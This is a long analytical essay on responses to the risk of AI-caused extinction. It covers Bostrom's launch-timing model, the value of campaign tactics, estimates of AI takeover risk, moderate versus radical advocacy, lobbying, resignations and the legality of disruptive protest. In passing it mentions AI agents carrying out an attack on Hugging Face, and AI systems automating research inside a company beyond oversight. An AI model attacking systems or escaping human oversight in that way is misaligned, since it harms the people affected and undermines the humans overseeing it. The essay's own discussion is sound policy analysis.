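Somebody who puts the risk at 50% should refuse the gamble in every case but one. Somebody who puts it at 5% should also refuse if the only benefit is wealth and the value of additional wealth falls at either of the faster rates. Longer lives would change that second answer, because once people are rich, they gain little from more money but still gain a lot from more years to enjoy it.

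Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. Suppose an AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and income loses its value at the middle rate. If lives stay the same length, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and more of them would be alive at any time.

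That result assumes that the only options are to take the gamble now or never have the benefits. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to let society pause to work on safety and to include growth from sources other than AI. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### Waiting for a safer launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that high risks might be worth taking. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everybody alive today will die of something and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

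In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence succeeded, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the gain in lifespan is enormous. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

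But 97% is the answer to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times, before any allowance for people caring less about the distant future:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by a tenth each year | Risk falls by half each year |
|---|---|---|
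| 5% | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

So even under a model that people cite in favour of speed, it is best to wait almost a decade if the risk is 50% and safety research makes moderate progress. In the middle column, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it started.

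We think Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting. He gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. The actual death rate is about 0.75%, because most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, when the risk at launch would be about 6%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but the best wait would still be years, not months.

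Bostrom's advice also depends on other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year and research makes no progress, his advice at a 50% risk changes from launching immediately to never launching. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it changes back to launching immediately. If he assumes that research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that plan because they think the system might kill everyone before the pause began.

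In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people would never accept a 95% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a very long life. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom's model doesn't include. The model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and letting the rest live for 1,400 years. Many people would find the certain killing monstrous, and some would think the gamble is even worse because it risks ending humanity.

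### Whether future people count

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who don't exist yet, and warns that a full answer would have to consider more than his paper does. If billions of future generations count as much as the people alive today, the deaths during a ten-year delay are tiny in comparison. According to *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, the standard case treats those deaths as negligible beside the loss of every future generation. On that view, even a 0.5% risk justifies a long delay, provided the delay lowers the risk.

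The longtermist argument may justify too much. Shulman and Thornley point out that it also implies governments should reduce the risk of extinction even if this demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which democratic governments can't do. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* compares accepting the argument to entering a catastrophic war because someone has calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Almost nobody would accept that reason for war, since nobody can predict consequences so far ahead. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we don't need a long-range forecast to know that extinction would be permanent. But the longtermist calculation also depends on how many future lives are at stake, and we can't know that number without such a forecast.

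A high risk can also make survival less valuable. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Suppose extinction is the only cause of death. At a constant risk of 1% a year, people can expect about 100 more years, so removing one year's risk gains them 1% of 100 years, or one year. At 10% a year, they can expect about ten more years, so removing one year's risk gains them 10% of ten years, which is also one year. A temporary reprieve is therefore worth no more when the risk is higher. The paradox largely disappears if the danger comes once, when somebody first builds superintelligence, and survivors are fairly safe afterwards.

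### What a tactic is worth

Campaigners don't choose policies. They choose tactics, such as lobbying or marching, that might make a policy more likely. Raising the chance of political success moves some probability from p0, the risk without it, to p1, the risk with it, so:

**fall in overall risk = rise in the chance of success × (p0 − p1)**

Take a tactic that raises the chance of success by one percentage point:

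| | Risk without success (p0) | Risk with success (p1) | Fall in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 10% | 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 points |
| Optimist | 5% | 3% | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 points |

The same tactic is worth 40 times as much to the pessimist as to the optimist. With about eight billion people alive, the pessimist's 0.8-point fall in risk would save 64 million lives on average, and the optimist's 0.02-point fall would save 1.6 million. The optimist therefore also has a reason to campaign, although one point is far more than most campaigns could realistically achieve.

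The tactic's value depends on the gap between p0 and p1, not on p0 alone, so someone with figures of 95% and 90% should value it less than someone with figures of 30% and 5%. Greenblatt's estimates for his five plans imply a gap of about 32 points, which would make the tactic worth 0.32 points.

A higher estimate of the risk makes a tactic's effect larger but doesn't determine whether the effect is good or bad. If the tactic backfires and lowers the chance of success by one point, it adds 0.8 points of risk on the pessimist's figures and 0.02 on the optimist's. Or suppose it has a 60% chance of raising the chance of success by one point and a 40% chance of lowering it by two. On average it lowers the chance by 0.2 points, so the pessimist has more reason than the optimist to avoid it.

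Tactics also have downsides, such as expense, lost time and arrests. A high estimate of the risk can justify accepting these downsides if a tactic helps, but it can't justify a tactic that makes success less likely.

Desperate people sometimes reply that they have nothing to lose, and there is some sense in this. If a ban has only a 1% chance, a tactic that backfires can lower that chance by at most one percentage point, while one that works might raise it by twenty. On these numbers, a tactic with a 10% chance of adding twenty points would be a good bet even if it reduced the chance of a ban to zero the other 90% of the time.

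But a backfire might also turn company staff against safety work, which would raise p0. If the chance of government action is 15%, a one-point rise in p0 would add 0.85 points to the overall risk, because it would apply in the other 85% of futures. That would outweigh the 0.32-point reduction from making government action one point more likely. Bostrom warns that pushing for a pause might also lead AI companies to unite and sideline their critics, or shift development to less cooperative countries. He shares Kokotajlo's worry that AI could advance suddenly when a pause ended, which would raise p1.

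### Why the sums can mislead

Nobody can measure whether a march changes the chance of a treaty by one percentage point or a thousandth of one. Even the effects of a successful policy are very uncertain. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a two-year pause that both sides keep leaves a 6.7% risk of catastrophe if AI's rapid rise would otherwise take 18 months, and a 26.1% risk if it would take 36 months.

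*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models rules for slowing a leading AI company. One rule cuts the risk from 75% to 8% and reduces the value customers get from five years of AI services by 13%. The rule seems worth adopting if these estimates are right, but they depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, no rule can keep the monthly risk under the chosen limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

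For someone choosing a tactic, errors of this kind matter less than being wrong about whether the tactic helps or harms. With p0 at 90%, raising p1 from 6.7% to 26.1% reduces the tactic's value by about a quarter, while mistaking a harmful tactic for a helpful one means its value is negative instead of positive.

The enormous stakes also make wishful thinking easy to excuse. Suppose a pessimist guesses that a protest raises the chance of success by one in a million. On the figures above, it saves 6,400 lives on average, enough to outweigh almost any ordinary downside. But nobody could tell whether the true effect is one in a million, zero, or one in a million in the wrong direction. People will tend to make the guess that supports what they already want to do, such as that protesting helps or that building AI is safe. Haggstrom considers Amodei intelligent enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's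 reasoning, but worries that Amodei may be too strongly motivated to notice them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that even without such errors, selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

Moral rules limit what a favourable calculation can justify, and they apply to both sides. An engineer who accepted Bostrom's figures could calculate that hiding a failed safety test would bring a launch forward by one day and save 170,000 lives if all went well. Most people would think the engineer must report the failure anyway, because nobody may secretly risk other people's lives on a private estimate. A campaigner who is sure that humanity will otherwise die is also acting on a private estimate, and the people a mistake would harm haven't agreed to the risk either.

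## Should people who fear extinction work inside institutions or campaign for a halt?

People who agree that AI will probably kill everyone unless governments act can still sensibly choose different careers. One might campaign for laws, while another who expects governments to act too late might try to make AI companies a little more careful. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates imply about a 43% risk of AI takeover if governments stay passive, advises people to focus mainly on companies because he thinks strong government action is unlikely.

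Greenblatt's estimates also show that the choice is hard, because it depends on how easily someone can influence companies compared with governments. His Plan D relies on a small team inside a mostly unconcerned company. In Plan C, a leading company spends its lead on safety, and in Plan A, governments cooperate closely. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk by 0.25 points, while moving it from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by 0.38. Someone who finds companies and governments equally hard to influence should therefore lobby governments, but someone who finds companies twice as easy should work on companies. In 2026 Greenblatt wrote that he expected government cooperation to reduce the risk by significantly less than he had estimated. That favours working on companies, unless a careful company would also reduce the risk by less than he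 thought.

The three main lawful strategies depend on different beliefs:

| Strategy | What has to be true about the risk | What has to be true about politics |
|---|---|---|
| Seek cheap safety measures at AI companies | Cheap measures can remove a worthwhile share of it | Companies will adopt some measures without a law |
| Brief lawmakers | It stays high unless laws restrain companies | Lawmakers will act once they understand the danger |
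| Build a mass movement | It stays high unless laws restrain companies | Lawmakers will act only if voters insist, and there is time to organise the voters |

None of these strategies depends on the risk of extinction being above 50%. Someone who puts it at 10% could reasonably choose any of them. But someone who thinks today's methods are hopeless has little reason to choose the first, however unlikely a ban may be.

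### Moderates and radicals

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, uses "moderates" for people who seek safety measures that AI companies could adopt with little burden. He uses "radicals" for people who seek burdensome restrictions on AI development, such as the staff of MIRI and PauseAI. Radicals often complain that moderates grow too friendly towards the companies they work with. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris agrees that this happens, but argues that moderate work also greatly helps people keep their beliefs accurate.

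His main reason is that moderates and radicals have different audiences. Moderates spend much of the day trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI. These staff notice bluffing, attack the weakest step of an argument and often teach the moderates something. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less and whose attention is hard to get, so confidence and slogans help them more than care does. Moderates also make specific requests, so they soon find out whether someone who claims to agree with them will do anything.

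Shlegeris bases this on his own experience, but he doesn't think it is a strong reason to believe moderates have the better strategy. He advises companies from outside, though, and thinks working inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgment.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds reasonable to other moderates. He cited a forecast with a median AGI date of 2050 and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk. He added that people who love being extremists go wrong too. Another commenter pointed out that moderate beliefs are different from moderate strategies. Greenblatt, for example, combines an alarming estimate with a moderate strategy. Shlegeris was defending the strategy, so examples of mistaken moderate beliefs don't refute him unless working with companies caused the mistakes.

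In the same comment, Yudkowsky said Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Others pointed out that the 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build a much more narrowly defined kind of system, and he accepted the correction. This is a small example of what Shlegeris means by an informed audience. It also shows that radicals can find one if they argue where experts will answer them.

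The participants disagreed about how much the moderates' old forecasts prove. Some thought the errors should have been obvious at the time. One replied that almost anything looks obvious afterwards, and that only predictions written down beforehand should count. By that standard, dated forecasts from both camps would be much better evidence than either camp's impression of the other.

### Briefing lawmakers

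ControlAI, a group campaigning to prohibit superintelligence, takes the opposite approach to Shlegeris and seeks out people who know very little about AI. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan, argues that they are worth talking to because they know so little.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians have never heard the case that AI could cause human extinction. Alfour says most AI policy organisations mistakenly act as though politicians have heard it and need persuading, so they guard their respectability and raise milder dangers first. ControlAI instead sends politicians cold emails, explains superintelligence and extinction risk in plain terms, and asks them to support binding regulation. Before it started, many experts warned that politicians weren't ready to hear this.

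In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States (ControlAI, 2026). With only one employee in Canada and one in Germany, it had raised the number of lawmakers briefed there from about 50 to over 100 in two months. By August, it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, with over 125 supporters in Britain and over 30 in Canada, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. The group also credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

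These are the group's own figures, but many of the supporters have backed it publicly, and the figures show that the experts' warning was wrong. They are weaker evidence of how lawmakers in general would respond. Roughly three in four of the British lawmakers who took a briefing became supporters, but politicians who answer a cold email about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who delete it. The British supporters make up less than a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament, and adding one's name to a campaign is a small commitment for a politician.

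In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government said it did not support the bill, which Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, had introduced under a procedure that seldom produces laws without the government's help.

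A British ban would also be only a first step. It would affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but MIRI's plan for an international ban depends mainly on the United States and China. ControlAI has been active in Washington only since mid-2025. It says it has briefed over 100 people there on extinction risk, counting both members of Congress and their staff.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

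In 2026 some campaigners went further than Alfour and argued that the whole field of AI safety has its priorities wrong, because the main obstacle is now a lack of political will, not of research. They point out that companies don't use many of the safety measures researchers already know about. Shlegeris himself has said that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. He has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite to adopt. If competition prevents companies from adopting the measures voluntarily, a law has to require them. An additional advocate might then do more good than an additional researcher, by helping to get existing measures adopted rather than adding another unused one to the list.

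This argument is strongest for AIs not much more capable than people. The campaigners concede that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so research could still be the bottleneck in preventing the danger that worries Yudkowsky most. They answer that researchers could tell when current methods were starting to fail if there were rules on testing and reporting incidents, and that a government willing to impose a pause would give researchers more time. The argument therefore suggests that some researchers should move into advocacy, but not that research has stopped mattering.

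Campaigning also depends on advocates being able to increase political will. Greenblatt takes the level of political will as given and plans what to do at each level, whereas campaigners want to raise it. Alfour hopes to do so by informing lawmakers. Kuperman argues in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that information won't be enough, because Congress often ignores even popular causes unless they threaten its members' seats. Most Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have opposed the embargo on Cuba than supported it since 1999, but it is still in place. Kuperman, who is much less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, concludes that people who fear it should work to elect different politicians.

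The British campaign is consistent with both diagnoses. Alfour can say that lawmakers responded as soon as they heard the case, while Kuperman can say that the government refused to act because refusing was unlikely to lose it any votes. If Alfour is right that politicians lack information, laws should follow once enough of them have been briefed. If Kuperman is right that they lack pressure, the list of supporters could keep growing for years without any law being passed.

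But electoral pressure is expensive. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising over $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Kuperman's own effort to make the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz president also shows how easily an electoral plan can come to depend on an unlikely win. A commenter objected that a 10% chance of persuading whoever wins the presidency would be worth far more than a 1% chance of electing an ally. Kuperman answered that campaigners can do both, and that politicians won't listen until they see that voters care.

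### Can a small movement become a large one?

A mass movement might supply that pressure, but it would have to grow enormously. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, warns that protests this small may do harm. According to research it summarises, persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and the first attempt works best of all. If people first hear about extinction from AI through a handful of protesters who seem like cranks, better arguments may fail later. The post therefore recommends informing the public before marching.

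An organiser replied that every big protest movement starts small, and that nobody had shown evidence that small protests backfire. They also said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40, although protests had spread to more cities. Another commenter had taken part in large protests against an American internet bill and a German railway station, and remembered no long series of small ones beforehand. But the railway station protests could draw on decades of environmental campaigning in the region. Neither side had more than a few examples, so the effect of small protests remains uncertain. The flat attendance in San Francisco is some reason to doubt that persistence alone will produce a mass movement.

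According to the same post, it was no longer worth trying to persuade American policymakers, because those in power had already made up their minds. This now looks too pessimistic. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax in September 2026, but by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails". Politicians' views on AI can evidently change in weeks, though in this case not enough to produce a binding law.

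### Joining and resigning

Jacob Coxon and Paul Christiano largely agreed about the danger from AI. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry, while Christiano announced the next day that he was joining OpenAI's board.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to build such powerful systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried about what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

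He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising for the company's technology. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his posts and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill appeared two weeks later. Sanders had already met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, so the resignation probably did more to publicize the bill than to cause it.

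Christiano thought the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take coordination within and between countries. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) also argues that developers can do a lot by themselves. They can slow down when necessary, publish evidence about the risk and work towards shared standards, all of which would make later coordination easier. At the time, he put the risk of losing control over the next year at 4%, and by November he had raised this to about 10%.

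He also received some real authority, since his committee at OpenAI has the final say on whether the company releases a new model. But this power may not cover the danger that worries him most, because AIs could automate AI research inside the company, and thieves could steal its methods, before anyone proposed a release. Joining the board hasn't silenced him, as he was already a member when he called for a pause in work on better algorithms. Constantin notes, however, that he didn't say whether anyone else at OpenAI agreed.

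Both choices make sense given what each man could expect to achieve. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable, and he had no formal power over how the company used them. By leaving, he withdrew that help and gained an audience. Christiano had not been working at OpenAI, and joining gave him a vote. Most employees have neither option, because they don't sit on a board and few resignation letters reach 100 million people, especially once readers have seen several. For them, the choice depends more on whether their daily work makes AI safer or mainly more powerful.

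Employees can also campaign without resigning. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill. He said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while publicly agreeing with Coxon and admitting that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Such statements may persuade people partly because the speakers still have something to lose.

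### Extinction or jobs?

Campaigners also disagree about what to tell people. Some want to state the danger of extinction plainly, while others want to start with harms people already feel, such as lost jobs, surveillance or risks to children.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons to talk about it openly. People notice when someone argues for a cause that isn't their real concern. Frank conversations with officials have gone better than talk of deepfakes or terrorism. Solving those other problems wouldn't stop superintelligence. And there may not be time to work up gradually from familiar harms to the risk of extinction. Soares recalls dinners where "people concerned about AI" brought up terrorism and an elected official said he was more afraid of superintelligence wiping everyone out.

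His evidence about officials comes mostly from his own meetings, and he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics. ControlAI also spoke plainly and won many supporters, which supports his view. But both spoke to politicians in private meetings, where there is time to explain, and voters may respond differently.

Most American voters polled in 2023 called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Yet when the research group Seismic polled people in 2025, existential risk came last among their concerns about AI in every demographic group. These results are compatible because people can agree that something matters and still care more about their jobs. Hostility to AI in general is widespread. In an NBC News poll, American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

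Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, concludes that talk of extinction will never draw the crowds that protests about jobs, children and data centres will. He blames all these problems on a few investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement with so many demands would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it had to compromise. He also thinks it might squander the field's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

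Soares's point about honesty doesn't count against every coalition. A campaigner who fears extinction and also sincerely wants to protect workers can march with a trade union without deceiving anyone, provided they don't conceal the first concern to win support for the second. Leicht's objection is harder to answer, because a law that compensates workers or blocks a local data centre could satisfy most of the marchers without making superintelligence less likely. Organisers could reduce this risk by making a ban on superintelligence one of the coalition's stated demands from the start.

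Few people have tested whether it works better to begin with jobs or extinction. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks, reports that in its research, messages worked better when they came from a leading AI professor in a trusted news outlet, and when they were longer. This helps in choosing a messenger, but doesn't settle which topic to begin with. A better test would show each message to a random half of a large sample, then ask months later whether people supported a ban and whether it would affect their vote. Making people angrier about AI wouldn't help if it changed neither answer.

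### Does one camp damage the other?

Radicals often accuse moderates of helping the companies. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post, argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading developers push towards AGI "under the banner of safety", until there was little meaningful difference between safety research and making AI more capable. In the best-known example, Christiano, while at OpenAI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method made models better behaved, but also much more useful as products.

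Safety work can also do political damage if it makes politicians think that companies have the problem under control. How much this matters depends on estimates of the risk. Suppose there is a 15% chance of major political change, which would reduce the risk to 10%. Without political change the risk is 45%, and safety work at companies lowers that to 40%. The work is then worth doing even if it nearly eliminates the chance of political change, because the overall risk rises only if that chance falls below 1%. Suppose instead that a pessimist puts the risk without political change at 95% and thinks company work would lower it to 93%. By those estimates, the work does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of political change from 15% to 12%. People who raise this objection to safety work and people who ignore it may therefore both be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

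Radicals could also damage moderate work. Company staff might stop listening to anyone they associate with a campaign to shut their company down, and regulation might become a partisan cause. Still, Shlegeris is excited about many radical projects, can imagine joining one, and says he works as a moderate mostly because he is better suited to it.

Each camp also supplies things the other needs. Campaigners constantly cite the attack on Hugging Face, but they know about the agents' reasoning because OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood read the records. Companies might have refused that access to people calling for their closure. Moderates, in turn, can ask for more when campaigning makes executives fear that refusing will lead to a law.

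## Does the danger justify disruptive protest, law-breaking or violence?

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner used to campaign with PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, threw them out because they wanted to break the law to stop AI, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban. Both sides feared extinction, so agreeing on its probability wouldn't have settled their dispute. A high estimate makes the effect of a blockade matter more, but it doesn't show whether the blockade will help or backfire.

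### Lawful protest and hunger strikes

PauseAI forbids violence and rejects civil disobedience that breaks the law. It also vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that people won't associate it with extreme views. That reason is practical, and Elmore adds a moral one when she praises "democratic change through democratic means". Neither reason depends on how large the risk is, so people who put it at 5% and people who put it at 95% can march together under the same rules.

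Hunger strikes are usually legal and endanger the striker rather than other people. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to AI development. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he received no response and gave up after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down".

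That month Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, with a smaller demand. They asked the company to say publicly that it would stop releasing more powerful models if its rivals agreed to stop too. Both ended their strikes within three weeks without getting that promise.

A hunger strike proves that the striker is sincere. That helps answer people who dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, but the main doubt about campaigners is whether they are right, and a hunger strike is no evidence of that. Amodei called for slower development a year later, but he gave other reasons. The London demand seems better designed, because a conditional promise is easy for a company to make and addresses its fear of being the only one to stop.

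### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Stop AI's members blocked OpenAI's entrances and a road outside its offices in September and October 2024. On 22 February 2025 they chained the front door shut and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chains, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. In August 2026, another group of protesters, 13 students, occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

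David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports direct but non-violent action, says AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". He argues from the size of the danger and a right to self-defence. Reichstadter has instead argued that "civil resistance works". He said so in 2022 during a 28-hour protest on top of a bridge in Washington against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). The ruling still stands, though one man's protest is hardly a fair test of civil resistance.

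Blocking a door on a Saturday doesn't noticeably delay superintelligence, so any benefit has to come from the attention it attracts. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came when about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference before the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers. Kaufmyn's jail sentence got much more coverage. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes the 69-year-old retired teacher as probably the first person to go to prison for protesting against the development of AI.

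This is roughly how civil disobedience is meant to work. The philosopher John Rawls described it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change laws or government policy. Protesters act openly and accept their punishment, which shows respect for the legal system as a whole. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences".

Rawls thought civil disobedience was normally justified only against serious injustice, and only after ordinary political appeals had failed. Imposing even a 5% chance of death on everyone without their consent is a serious injustice, so the risk doesn't need to be above 50%. It is less clear whether ordinary appeals have failed. ControlAI has won over many British lawmakers, but their government still refused to back a ban.

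### Pleading necessity

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses an illegal act done to prevent a more serious harm. Stop AI had announced the same defence for the 2024 blockades, arguing that OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes an activist who claimed a "right of necessity" against "an imminent threat to our lives".

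The legal test for the necessity defence is strict. It requires an emergency, a threat of physical harm and the lack of a lawful alternative. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors also consider whether the act created a greater danger than it avoided, and whether a reasonable person would have thought it necessary. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, by the lawyer John M. Simpson, reports that in April 2026 the court rejected the defence for an animal-rights activist who had entered a chicken farm and a duck farm, although it reversed two counts because of a faulty jury instruction.

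| Requirement | How a high risk of extinction bears on it |
|---|---|
| An emergency that threatens physical harm | It makes the harm enormous, but not necessarily imminent |
| No adequate lawful alternative | It doesn't remove the lawful alternatives |
| An act that creates no greater danger than it avoids | It helps only if the act makes extinction less likely |
| A belief that a reasonable person would share | Expert warnings help, though experts disagree |

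It may become easier to argue that the danger is imminent. By November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at roughly 10%, and a court might treat that differently from a danger with no date. But a 10% chance within a year still falls far short of the usual emergency, such as a house fire in which somebody breaks in to rescue the person inside.

Showing that there was no lawful alternative is harder still. The premise is that the remedy is political, and someone who believes it can lobby, vote, sue or protest on the pavement. A defendant could answer that politics will be too slow, but would then have to explain how blocking one company's door could be faster. Stop AI hopes that blockades will lead to a law, so they are another form of political pressure and a poor fit for a defence meant for emergencies.

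In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four charges, even though the AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness for the defence. The Israeli report *הראשונה בעולם* (ynet, 2026) says the jurors did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Because of concerns about free speech, the judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, had to serve seven days of it, and was ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

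The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". But the jury didn't have to decide how dangerous AI is. Jurors who thought extinction quite likely could still have convicted Kaufmyn because she could have moved to the pavement. Her group has since begun demonstrating at City Hall. Kaufmyn said of the city's legislators, "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," which comes close to conceding that she had a lawful alternative.

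### What research on protest suggests

Nobody has measured how a blockade of an AI company changes support for a ban, so the evidence comes from protests for other causes. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), in which people read about or watched protests of differing severity for causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants consistently gave less support to movements that blocked roads or damaged property than to those that protested more mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also became less sympathetic to the cause, mostly regardless of their previous politics.

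The experiments randomly assigned people to the different protests, so the protests caused the difference. But the researchers measured immediate reactions, not votes or laws, and everyone in an experiment has to pay attention to the protest. Outside an experiment, a small group may think it worth annoying some people if nobody would otherwise notice its protest. Feinberg and his colleagues call this a dilemma because extreme protests can also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions. The dilemma is sharper for AI than for abortion, because many people are still forming an opinion about AI and a blockade may be the first thing they hear about it.

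An unpopular group might still help its more moderate allies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal-rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. When the radicals used extreme tactics, support for the moderates rose because they seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

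A British study found something similar outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the protests, so other news might have contributed.

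This effect would help PauseAI only if people knew it was a different group from Stop AI. In the experiments, the researchers explained which group did what, but people following the news could easily confuse two small organisations with similar names. Friends of the Earth also had decades of public recognition before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas most people have never heard of either AI group. The positive radical flank effect is therefore less likely for AI now, but may become more likely as the moderate groups grow.

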